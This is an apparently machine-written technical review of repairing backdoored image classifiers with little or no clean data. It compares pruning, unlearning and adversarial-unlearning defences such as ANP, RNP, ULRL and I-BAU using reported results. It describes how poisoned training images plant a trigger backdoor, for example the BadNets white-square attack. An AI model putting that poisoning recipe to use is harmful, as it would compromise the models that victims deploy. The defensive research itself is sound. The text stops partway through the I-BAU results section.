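# How much clean data backdoor removal needs, and what data-free methods give up

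## Backdoors, trusted data and the measures of a repair

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger can make an image classifier put almost any picture into a class the attacker has chosen, the target class. Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. Researchers have studied such attacks on deep networks since 2017 and have published defences since 2018. One family of defences repairs a finished model by trying to remove the backdoor while keeping everything else the network has learned. Most of these repairs need a small set of inputs that the defender believes to be clean. How small that set can be, and what a repair loses without one, varies a good deal between kinds of method.

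### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

CIFAR-10, the standard test bed in this field, is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 2,500 of the training images (5%), adds a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to the bottom left corner of each, and changes their labels to "ship". The victim then trains a network on all 50,000 training images in the usual way.

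Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels. The 2,500 altered images mostly show cats, trucks and other objects, and only the square reliably appears with the label "ship", so the network learns to treat the square as a strong sign of "ship". It learns to recognise objects as usual from the other 47,500 images, so its ordinary performance hardly suffers. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, ran an attack of this type with a square trigger and 2,500 poisoned images. Their network still classified 87.83% of clean test images correctly, but it classified 97.90% of images with the square as the target class.

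This attack is called BadNets, and later attacks vary each part of it. The Blended attack mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Input-aware and sample-specific attacks compute a different trigger for every image, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. Clean-label attacks keep the original labels and put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. An attacker who runs the whole training process has even more freedom, because the victim sees neither the data nor the procedure.

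### What the defender has

The defender usually receives a trained network from someone else, either as a download or from a training service. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. The defender can read and change every weight but has neither the training data nor an example of the trigger. Chai and Chen add that the defender does not know which class is the target or whether the model has a backdoor.

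The defender's one resource is the trusted set, a small number of inputs, usually with correct labels, that the defender believes to be clean. The set is assumed to be too small to train a good network from scratch, since a defender with enough clean data could discard the suspect model and train a new one. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) states the goal formally as f(x + δ) = f(x), where f is the repaired network, x is a clean input and δ is the change that the trigger makes to it. The repaired network should give the same answer with or without the trigger, and that answer should still be a good one.

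### Three jobs for clean inputs

A repair can use clean inputs for up to three purposes, and a method that needs few inputs for one purpose may need many for another.

Fine-Pruning, a repair method from 2018, uses trusted data for all three jobs. It builds on the observation that some filters in the last convolutional layer (small pattern detectors, each producing one channel of output) stay inactive on clean images and activate only when the trigger is present. To locate the parts that carry the backdoor, the defender runs the trusted images through the suspect model and ranks the filters by average activity. The defender then removes the least active filters one by one, checks accuracy after each removal on a held-back portion of the trusted set, and stops when accuracy drops below a chosen level. Finally, the defender trains the pruned network a little further on the trusted images to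 recover the ordinary accuracy lost in pruning.

Other methods fold two of the jobs into one formula. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, give every neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and choose the masks to make this sum small:

α × (error on the trusted images) + (1 − α) × (error on the same images after the worst small disturbance of the neurons)

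The first term protects accuracy. The second locates the backdoor, because neurons that carry one are unusually sensitive to such disturbances. The user still has to choose α and the mask value below which to prune a neuron. Wu and Wang use 0.2 for both.

That last job is hard largely regardless of the trusted set's size, because a defender without the trigger can measure accuracy but not whether the backdoor is gone. In one comparison, Wu and Wang took a network with a Blended backdoor, on which the trigger worked every time, and simply continued training it on 500 clean images. At a low learning rate, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.82% to 92.12%, and the trigger still worked on 47.17% of images. At double that rate, accuracy fell to 88.98% and the trigger worked on 10.20%. A defender choosing between the two settings by clean accuracy would have picked the lower rate, which removed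 less of the backdoor.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that, in general, tuning on held-out clean data can only protect accuracy, and that it uses up images needed for the other jobs. To avoid this, Wu and Wang suggest tuning against a known attack, such as BadNets, and using the same setting against unknown ones. They found similar trends across the attacks they tried. But the defender then needs a model with a known backdoor to tune on, and making one takes training data.

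### Clean accuracy, attack success and recovery

Researchers, who have the trigger, score a repair with three numbers. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered test images that it classifies correctly.

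Papers leave out recovery accuracy more often than any other measure. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat with the white square in the corner "ship" before the repair and "dog" afterwards. ASR counts this as a success, and only recovery accuracy shows that the trigger still causes a wrong answer. Of the methods that Dunnett and colleagues surveyed, the inventors of only one had published a test of recovery accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' condition f(x + δ) = f(x) requires recovery, since a network that satisfied it would be exactly as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones.

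Because networks start from different accuracies, Dunnett and colleagues divide the losses by the accuracy before the repair. Their accuracy reduction ratio is (ACC before − ACC after) / ACC before, and their recovery difference ratio is (ACC before − recovery accuracy after) / ACC before. The ideal value of both is 0. A nine-point drop in accuracy gives a reduction ratio of 0.10 if the network started at 90%, and 0.18 if it started at 50%.

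Papers compute ASR in two ways, which give different scores for a perfect repair. Wu and Wang exclude test images that truly belong to the target class, because classifying those images correctly is no evidence that the trigger works. A perfect repair then scores close to 0. Chai and Chen include these images, so if the target class is "ship", every ship the repaired network recognises still counts as a successful attack. With c equally common classes, a perfect repair then scores about 1/c, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Chai and Chen count a backdoor as removed when ASR is below 1.5/c, or 15% on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues also accept values near the rate of random guessing, and mark a defence as failed when it leaves ASR above 20%.

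A rough conversion is possible when the classes are equally common:

ASR (all images) = (1 − 1/c) × ASR (target class dropped) + (1/c) × s

Here s is the share of triggered target-class images that the network still classifies correctly. With ten classes and s at 90%, an ASR of 0 with the target class dropped becomes 9% with it kept, and the 15% cut-off with it kept corresponds to a little under 7% with it dropped. So a table that keeps the target class and shows 10% throughout may describe repairs as good as those in a table that drops it and shows 1%.

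When the ASR test set includes target-class images, a lower ASR is also not always better. Chai and Chen report a repair, using 50 trusted images against a watermark trigger, that ends at an ASR of 3.43%. With ten equal classes, a tenth of the triggered images belong to the target class, so at most about a third of those kept their correct label. The repair seems to have pushed the network away from the target class, at least when the trigger is present.

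None of these numbers means much alone, because a network that guesses at random also has a low ASR. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defence papers from nine leading conferences, found that about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences were reported with an ASR, but only 48% and 39% with clean accuracy. Part of the gap may come from defences that only detect backdoors and so have no repaired model to score.

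### Budgets in percentages, images and samples per class

Authors also state the size of the trusted set in different units. Wu and Wang use 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which are 5,000, 500 and 50 images. Zeng and colleagues count images, from 5,000 down to 100. Chai and Chen go down to a "one-shot" setting of one image per class, or ten images in total. Dunnett and colleagues use 2, 10 and 100 samples per class, whatever the dataset. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fixes the share at 5%. The table converts these units for the three datasets that recur most often. The third, Tiny-ImageNet, has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

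| Budget | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per class ("one-shot") | 10 images | 43 images | 200 images |
| 2 per class | 20 images (0.04%) | 86 images (0.2%) | 400 images (0.4%) |
| 10 per class | 100 images (0.2%) | 430 images (1.1%) | 2,000 images (2%) |
| 100 per class | 1,000 images (2%) | 4,300 images (11%) | 20,000 images (20%) |
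| 1% of training set | 500 images (50 per class) | 392 images (about 9 per class) | 1,000 images (5 per class) |
| 5% of training set | 2,500 images (250 per class) | 1,960 images (about 46 per class) | 5,000 images (25 per class) |

The same percentage or per-class count can thus mean very different amounts of data. One per cent is 50 examples per class on CIFAR-10 but 5 on Tiny-ImageNet. Two examples per class on Tiny-ImageNet is 400 images, nearly as many as the 500 in Wu and Wang's 1% of CIFAR-10. At 100 per class, the defender holds a fifth of the Tiny-ImageNet training set, and it becomes harder to assume that they could not train a usable network alone.

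### When there is no trusted set

Some defenders have no clean inputs from the same source as the training data. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* that companies often train on proprietary data, and that model libraries such as TensorFlow Hub let users download networks without the data behind them. Even a defender who has the training set cannot use it until someone has inspected or filtered it, because it may contain the poisoned images. Images collected elsewhere, or generated, may differ from those the network saw in training.

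Methods for this situation are often called "data-free", a term that covers two different things. A strictly data-free method uses only the suspect model's weights and, at most, random noise. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) compute from the weights alone how strongly each channel can react to a change in the input, then remove the channels that stand out from the rest of their layer. One number, fixed in advance, determines how far a channel must stand out to be removed.

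An in-distribution-data-free method uses no data from the training set's source, but may use other images or a network trained on them. Chen and colleagues, who use this term, repair a CIFAR-10 classifier with an image generator trained on STL-10, a different collection of object photographs. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) describes a repair that can run on unlabelled images from another source. A defender with an unusual task, such as classifying a rare kind of medical scan, may find suitable outside images as hard to get as the original ones.

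Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data an unrealistic assumption where models circulate among large user communities, as on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They list defences that need neither clean nor poisoned training data as an open challenge. But they would allow "same-distribution samples not from the training set", so a defender repairing a traffic-sign classifier could still use new photographs of signs. They also assume, under every threat model they consider, that the defender has a clean holdout set for measuring accuracy. A strictly data-free defender has no such set, and so cannot tell how much the repair has reduced ordinary accuracy.

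## Pruning backdoor neurons with few clean samples

Pruning ought to need fewer trusted images than fine-tuning, because the defender only has to decide which parts of the network to remove. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on those images and has to find a new value for every weight. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, is based on this idea, and papers on later methods for small trusted sets usually compare against it.

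### How ANP finds the neurons

Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean images. ANP instead tries to activate the backdoor neurons without the trigger by changing the neurons themselves.

A neuron (in an image network, one filter) computes

h = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the output of the previous layer, w and b are the neuron's weights and bias, and σ is typically a function that turns negative sums into zero. ANP rescales the weights and the bias by small relative amounts:

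h = σ((1 + δ) w · x + (1 + ξ) b)

Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, and neither can exceed a budget ε in magnitude. With ε at 0.4, a neuron's weights and bias can each grow or shrink by up to 40%. A gradient search then looks for the δ and ξ values that most increase the error on the trusted images.

Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks (a standard 18-layer image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At every budget the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. The clean network tended to misclassify images as a class unconnected with any attack, while the backdoored networks put most of their misclassified images in the target class, although none contained a trigger. This is probably because a backdoor neuron's output is near zero on clean images, and a modest rescaling is enough to raise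 its sum until it responds to them too.

Class imbalance does not account for the effect. BadNets relabels images, so the target class had 7,250 training images and each of the others only 4,750, and a network might drift towards a class merely because it is large. Wu and Wang tested this by training a clean network on an equally unbalanced set. Its error rate under disturbance was close to that of the ordinary clean network.

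Sensitivity alone does not settle what to prune, because disturbing the neurons harms a clean network too. ANP therefore chooses the neurons' masks m by solving

min over m of [ α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

where L is the classification error on the trusted images. As before, the first term protects clean accuracy and the second locates the backdoor. At ε = 0.4, a neuron with a mask of 1 can have its weights scaled up to 1.4 times their original size. With a mask of 0 the limit is 0.4 times. The sum therefore falls when the masks shrink the neurons whose amplification does the most damage. The trusted images do not help to tune the method, because α, ε and the pruning threshold are fixed beforehand.

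All masks start at 1. In each round ANP takes a batch of trusted images, draws a random disturbance, and moves it one step in the direction that raises the error. It then moves the masks one step in the direction that lowers the whole sum. After 2,000 rounds it sets every mask below 0.2 to zero and returns the rest to 1. The surviving weights keep their original values, and no fine-tuning follows. Batch normalisation, which standardises each filter's output, would cancel the disturbance, so in the many networks that use it ANP disturbs and masks that step's scale and shift instead.

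The method depends mostly on the search for the worst disturbance. When Wu and Wang left it out (α = 1), no mask came close to zero and the ASR stayed high throughout. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons in order of their masks still removed the backdoor, but it also removed useful neurons, and clean accuracy fell sharply.

More search steps can make ANP better or worse at removing a backdoor, depending on the budget. Against the Blend trigger, with 500 images and a small budget of 0.1, one step led ANP to prune 159 neurons and left an ASR of 65.19%, while ten steps led it to prune 259 and lowered the ASR to 0.90%. With a budget of 0.4, one step pruned 233 neurons and gave an ASR of 0.46%, while ten steps pruned 296 and gave 31.34%. Under a large budget, so many neurons become sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out.

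On ordinary image classifiers the settings carry over fairly well. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 worked on four architectures, though the small network MobileNet-V2 needed a budget of 0.2 because the masks failed to converge at 0.4. Other kinds of model need quite different values. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes ANP as a baseline on the small adapter modules of models that process images and text, again with 500 clean samples, but with a budget of 0.012 and a threshold of 0.5.

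### 4,810 masks and 50 images

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons as ANP defines them, and Wu and Wang give this as the reason so few images suffice. With 500 trusted images, ANP fits about ten masks per image, while fine-tuning fits about 22,000 weights per image. With 50 images, the figures are about 96 and 220,000. Masks can also switch a feature off but cannot replace it with a new one that happens to fit a few dozen images. These counts do not predict how many images are enough, which has to be found by experiment.

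Wu and Wang set aside 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images before training the backdoored networks, and drew the trusted sets from those. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) as percentages averaged over five runs. Fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.01. In the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack, the trigger makes the network classify images from each class as the next class. The clean-label attack puts small checkerboards in the corners of target-class images, and SIG overlays a faint wave pattern on target-class images.

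| Attack | Before repair | ANP, 5,000 images | ANP, 500 | ANP, 50 | Fine-tuning, 5,000 | Fine-tuning, 500 | Fine-tuning, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7 / 100.0 | 93.0 / 3.3 | 90.2 / 0.5 | 86.6 / 0.5 | 87.7 / 2.6 | 90.5 / 11.7 | 88.9 / 82.6 |
| Blend | 94.8 / 100.0 | 93.9 / 2.1 | 93.4 / 0.5 | 88.1 / 5.7 | 88.4 / 0.9 | 92.1 / 47.2 | 91.2 / 100.0 |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.9 / 98.5 | 93.4 / 1.3 | 92.6 / 0.9 | 88.5 / 1.8 | 85.6 / 4.7 | 88.7 / 1.0 | 88.2 / 1.2 |
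| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.1 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 0.8 | 92.8 / 0.9 | 85.7 / 1.4 | 86.5 / 1.9 | 89.1 / 1.4 | 84.2 / 14.7 |
| Clean-label | 93.8 / 99.9 | 93.4 / 3.7 | 92.7 / 4.0 | 86.7 / 0.2 | 87.1 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 12.5 | 91.1 / 50.3 |
| SIG | 93.6 / 94.3 | 93.7 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 0.3 | 89.5 / 2.9 | 87.0 / 0.9 | 91.2 / 0.4 | 90.0 / 12.6 |
| Average | 94.0 / 97.6 | 93.5 / 1.9 | 92.5 / 1.2 | 87.5 / 2.1 | 87.1 / 2.1 | 90.5 / 12.4 | 88.9 / 43.6 |

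Cutting ANP's clean data from 5,000 images to 50 hardly changes the average ASR, but clean accuracy falls from half a point below its starting value to six and a half points below. When fine-tuning has too few images, the main problem is that the backdoor survives. With 50 images, the Blend trigger still worked every time in all five runs. Doubling the learning rate left the ASR for Blend at 99.99% and lowered average accuracy over the six attacks to about 80%.

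Clean accuracy is again a poor guide to which repair is better. With 50 images, fine-tuning keeps slightly higher clean accuracy than ANP (88.9% against 87.5%), but the trigger still works 44% of the time after fine-tuning.

Wu and Wang write that ANP always brings the ASR below 5%, even with 50 images, but their result for Blend is 5.70%, with a standard deviation of 8.87 over five runs. Since an ASR cannot be negative, at least one of those runs must have ended at roughly 20% or more. A defender makes one repair, so the bad run matters more than the average. The BadNets results for 50 and 500 images are identical (0.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.17), which may be a copying error. Chai and Chen later re-tested ANP with 10 to 5,000 images.

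### Why fine-tuning keeps more accuracy with fewer images

Surprisingly, fine-tuning on 500 images preserves more accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 for all six attacks in the table. Wu and Wang suggest that a network easily overfits a small set. Once it classifies all 500 images correctly, the error is close to zero and the weights barely change, so the network keeps both its accuracy and its backdoor. With 5,000 images there are more errors to correct, so the weights change more, and the network loses the backdoor along with some of its original accuracy.

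In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images, at the learning rate of the original training. Accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%, and the attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the weights of most of the 512 neurons barely changed. The gradients, which determine how far each weight moves, were tiny and no larger for neurons tied to the backdoor than for the rest.

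This network kept its backdoor with 2,500 images, while Wu and Wang's lost a similar one with 5,000. The source of the images is probably part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues used training images, which the network had already fitted. Wu and Wang used images the network had never seen, on which it still made mistakes. The comparison is loose because the trigger, the share of poisoned images and the training schedule also differed. Still, it suggests that a few hundred new images may do more for fine-tuning than the same number from the original training data.

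Other work supports the idea that how far the weights move matters. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned on all the available clean data, to rule out a shortage of data as the reason the backdoor survived. The error on clean images fell steadily, but the network remained in a region where the trigger still worked. Moving the weights away from their starting values weakened the backdoor while preserving clean performance. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on data from the original distribution removes a backdoor, and that a large initial learning rate speeds this up. The proof assumes an error surface with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have.

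A small clean set does not cover the whole range of the training data, so a network whose weights change a lot to fit that set loses accuracy on the data it leaves out. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that this loss is larger when the defender tunes all layers than when only one layer can change.

### Making the network forget and recover

ANP also has trouble with some backdoors at 500 images. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tested it against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and found an average ASR of 14.25% after pruning. Against FC, an attack that makes the network's backdoor features overlap with clean ones, ANP only reduced the ASR to 74.75%, and accuracy fell from 94.67% to 81.97%. They suspect that neurons used for both clean and backdoor features do not stand out when ANP perturbs them.

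Their own method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), exposes the backdoor differently, in three steps.

1. **Forget.** RNP trains the network backwards on the trusted images, adjusting all weights to raise the error, until accuracy on those images is down to guessing (10% on CIFAR-10).
2. **Recover.** It then freezes the damaged weights and attaches a mask between 0 and 1 to each filter. It adjusts only the masks, on the same images, to bring the error down again.
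3. **Prune.** It returns to the original, undamaged network and removes the filters whose masks ended up low.

RNP's recovery step is deliberately coarse, because adjusting every weight again would largely undo the forgetting and reveal nothing about the backdoor. Instead, it adjusts one number per filter, called a mask, which can only turn the filter down or leave it alone. Li and colleagues describe the result as the network reusing backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean ones. Another, simpler reading is that after the forgetting step, the network puts nearly every clean image in the target class, so the quickest way to reduce the error with masks alone is to turn down the filters that push towards that class.

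Li and colleagues checked that both forgetting and recovering are necessary, using 500 images. On a BadNets network with 93.40% accuracy and an ASR of 100%, pruning straight after forgetting cut the ASR to 0 but also cut accuracy to 40.5%. Recovering without forgetting left the network almost unchanged, at 93.39% accuracy and 100% ASR. The full procedure gave 92.22% accuracy and 0.20% ASR.

Over the twelve attacks, RNP with 500 images reduced the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03% and average accuracy from 93.54% to 92.18%. Against FC, it reduced the ASR to 1.80%. It also removed fewer filters than ANP, for example 41 instead of 94 for BadNets. ANP did better against the Dynamic attack, the input-aware trigger under another name, with an ASR of 9.20% compared with RNP's 15.24%. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, RNP ended at an ASR of 8.87% and an accuracy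 of 85.91%, and ANP at 18.43% and 72.91%. The researchers describe the budget as 1% of clean data for both datasets, but 500 images are about 4% of the subset's 12,406.

RNP also needs trusted images for tuning. The defender adjusts the pruning threshold until accuracy has dropped by about two points. In the BadNets test, a threshold of 0.65 removed 23 filters and left the ASR at 81%, with accuracy at 92.8%. A threshold of 0.70 removed 41 filters and left the ASR at 0.2%, with accuracy at 92.22%. At 0.80, accuracy was down to 86.92%. Going from 0.65 to 0.70 removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by only about half a point, which is too little for a few hundred test images to show reliably. Pruning until accuracy has dropped by two points avoids this problem by deliberately pruning somewhat more than necessary.

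More trusted images did not make RNP better overall. Li and colleagues tried 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 images against five attacks. As the set grew, the ASR fell further for most attacks, but accuracy fell too. Against the Dynamic and clean-label attacks, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% at 5,000 images. They guess that the triggers of these attacks resemble ordinary features because they cover the whole image, and that more thorough forgetting leads RNP to prune clean neurons by mistake.

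Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. They gave every method 5% of the training set, but RNP failed with that much data, so they cut its share to 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, that is 250 images, and RNP left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 29.28% with 88.99% accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it is 500 images for 200 classes. ASR fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on the BadNets network dropped from 56.23% to 21.91%.

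RNP also works less well when the attacker poisons fewer images. Li and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images for BadNets on CIFAR-10 while keeping 500 trusted ones. Accuracy after RNP was 92.22% with 5,000 poisoned images, 84.8% with 500 and 56.32% with 250. ANP did worse. With 500 poisoned images, its accuracy was 59.42% and the trigger still worked on 75.8% of images, and with 250 its accuracy was 14.42%. A backdoor learned from few examples seems to be harder to separate from useful neurons. Fine-tuning on the trusted images after RNP raised accuracy in the 250-image case to 77.29%. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact network with little spare capacity, both methods removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy. On the BadNets network, accuracy fell from 76.74% to 65.62% with RNP and to 34.31% with ANP.

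### Why forgetting clean images exposes the backdoor

The trusted images contain no trigger, so it is not obvious why forgetting them should affect the backdoor. Li and colleagues hold that the forgetting mostly damages neurons used for clean images and leaves the backdoor neurons largely intact, but Lin and colleagues found that the backdoor neurons are among those that change the most.

They measured this by making the network forget clean images and, separately, triggered images, which a real defender would not have. Each time, they added up the absolute changes in each neuron's weights from the original network. Across four attacks the two sets of changes were strongly correlated, so neurons that changed a lot when the network forgot clean images also tended to change a lot when it forgot the trigger.

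Their explanation is that some neurons in a backdoored network respond far more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones. Forgetting clean images raised the responses to triggered images further but changed the responses to clean images only slightly. The stronger backdoor responses then overwhelm the clean features, and accuracy drops.

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) argues that training a model to increase its error on clean images can do so by altering the backdoor weights, whichever class the image shows. Suppose the backdoor's target class is "ship". If the clean image shows a cat, strengthening the backdoor neurons increases the error by making "ship" more likely. If the image shows a ship, pushing the same neurons the other way increases the error.

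This account fits the other evidence better. Li and colleagues observed that a network made to fail on clean images tends to put them in the target class, and Wu and Wang saw the same when they disturbed neurons. After making a network forget, Li and colleagues could use it to identify the target class, and they did so correctly for all ten attacks they tried. On this account, ANP and the forgetting methods both raise the error on clean images and look for the neurons responsible, but they differ in how freely they let the weights move.

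Lin and colleagues also tested how well different rankings identify backdoor neurons. Their standard was the change in a neuron's response when the trigger is added to an image, which can't be measured without the trigger. At every share of neurons selected, the ranking by weight change overlapped with this standard more than the rankings from Fine-Pruning, ANP and RNP did. It also overlapped more than a data-free ranking computed from the weights. But the overlap is far from complete, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) still describes the rate at which such methods find the strongest backdoor neurons as limited.

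Pruning the wrong neurons lowers accuracy, and fine-tuning to restore it can revive the backdoor. Lin and colleagues set to zero the weights that had changed most, which reduced the ASR of a Blended backdoor to 0 and left accuracy at 82.72%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images restored accuracy to 91.40%, but the ASR rose to 6.39%. When they penalised large gradients during fine-tuning, the ASR rose only to 2.61%. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests both a mask and its inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, and its inverse should do the opposite.

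### Forgetting, then relearning a few neurons

ULRL ("unlearn and relearn"), by Min and colleagues, searches only the last layer of the network for backdoor neurons. That layer has one neuron per class, so on CIFAR-10 the method chooses among ten.

ULRL begins like RNP, by training the whole network backwards on the trusted images, but it stops when accuracy on them falls below 20%. It then compares the last layer's weights before and after, and flags neurons whose change is far out of line with the others. After that it restores the original network, gives the flagged neurons new random weights, and fine-tunes the whole network on the trusted images to minimise

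error on the trusted images + α · (sum over flagged neurons of cos(new weights, old weights))

The cosine is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The second term therefore pushes each flagged neuron away from its old direction, so that fine-tuning does not restore its backdoor behavior. Feature Shift Tuning, a 2023 method, also resets the last layer and pushes its weights away from their old direction, but for every class.

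Min and colleagues describe a network with a Blended backdoor targeting class 0, an accuracy of 93.47% and an ASR of 99.92%. After two passes of backward training, accuracy had fallen to 46.6% on the trusted images and 4.18% on test images. The final comparison flagged the neurons for class 0 and class 6, with scores of 23.20 and 12.43 against a cut-off of 3.5. The class 6 flag was a false alarm, but a fairly harmless one, since resetting both neurons changed only 1,026 of the network's millions of parameters. The ASR was still 28.09% early in the relearning but fell to 0.49% by the eighth pass, with accuracy at 90.43%.

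With 500 trusted images on CIFAR-10, ULRL reduced the ASR to 1.23% on average over twelve attacks and raised average accuracy by 0.66 points. The accuracy gain is due to three networks that started at about 83 to 85%, well below the others, and gained between 3.6 and 8.9 points from the repair. The other nine lost about one point on average. On Tiny-ImageNet, the reported average gain of 4.57 points is due to one network, which had 2.04% accuracy after the attack and about 57% after the repair. The other eight lost 1.7 points on average.

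The results were weaker on a second architecture, VGG19-BN, where ULRL left an average ASR of 12.66% on CIFAR-10. This was slightly above ANP (11.36%) and RNP (10.37%), though ULRL reduced accuracy less than either. SSBA, an attack with a separate trigger for each image, still worked on 36.93% of test images, and the image-warping attack WaNet on 25.72%. All these attacks had a single target class. If a backdoor sent each class to a different one, the changes might spread over every neuron in the last layer, and an outlier test could miss them.

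In the same comparison, RNP with 500 images lowered accuracy by an average of 9.61 points on the first architecture, compared with 1.36 points in the tests by Li and colleagues. The set of attacks, the exact network and the choice of threshold all differed, and RNP is sensitive to the threshold.

The counting argument for ANP applies to only half of ULRL. Finding the suspicious neurons among ten should take very little data, but the relearning step adjusts all the weights, as plain fine-tuning does. Min and colleagues tested both architectures on CIFAR-10 with 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 images. With 50 or 100, results varied considerably and the ASR stayed too high for several subtler attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. They suspect that with so few images the forgetting step fails to identify the right neurons. Results improved markedly at 250 images and were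 best between 500 and 1,000. One clean-label attack still had an ASR of 11.56% with 500 images but was eliminated with 1,000. Results began to fluctuate at 2,500 images, and at 5,000 they did not improve further for some attacks.

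## Adversarial unlearning and weight masking with few clean samples

ANP and the forgetting methods look for the backdoor inside the network, but a defender can also look for it at the input. In adversarial unlearning, the defender searches for input changes that make the network misclassify almost any picture, then trains the network to resist them. The search may find the trigger or something that works the same way. Later papers usually compare against Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021.

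### How I-BAU works

I-BAU looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i) ]

Here x_i and y_i are the n trusted images and their labels, L is the classification error, and C limits the size of the input change δ. The inner search looks for the single change that raises the average error most when added to every trusted image. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. I-BAU uses one universal perturbation for all images, rather than one per image as in ordinary adversarial training, because a fixed trigger also works on every image. The search only pushes images away from their correct class, since the defender does not know the target class.

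Older methods such as Neural Cleanse (2019) rebuild a candidate trigger for each class and train the network to resist the suspicious ones. They assume that the attacker targets only a few classes. Zeng and colleagues tested a BadNets trigger that makes the network label each class as the next one. The attack success rate was 82.88% after Neural Cleanse and 10.46% after I-BAU, but I-BAU lowered clean accuracy from 86.38% to 80.34%.

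The obvious way to solve the formula is to alternate between finding the perturbation and training against it as if it were fixed. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on a BadNets network, and the ASR fell erratically and ended at very different values across runs. They blame the standard search for universal perturbations, which computes a perturbation for each image and adds them up, so they can cancel out. They also point out that treating the perturbation as fixed is correct only when it is the worst one, which a short search rarely finds.

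I-BAU's implicit gradient accounts for how the worst perturbation shifts when the weights change. It estimates that shift from the curvature of the error around the current perturbation, so each weight update depends less on finding the worst perturbation exactly.

Each round starts again from δ = 0, takes a few steps that raise the error, and then updates the weights once. On CIFAR-10 with a single target class, one round was usually enough to bring the ASR below 20%. This took 6.82 seconds on average, compared with 384.92 seconds for Neural Cleanse. The limit C is fairly easy to set. Zeng and colleagues tried several limits on GTSRB against a watermark trigger whose size on the same scale is 8.7. Limits above that value removed the backdoor, and raising the limit reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

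### Results with 5,000 to 100 images

Most of the I-BAU experiments use 5,000 trusted images. Zeng and colleagues tested smaller sets on one case, a small VGG network with six convolutional layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the images poisoned. The trigger was the Trojan watermark, a pattern that the attacker optimises to excite particular neurons. Before unlearning, the network had an accuracy of 84.92% and an ASR of 99.96%.

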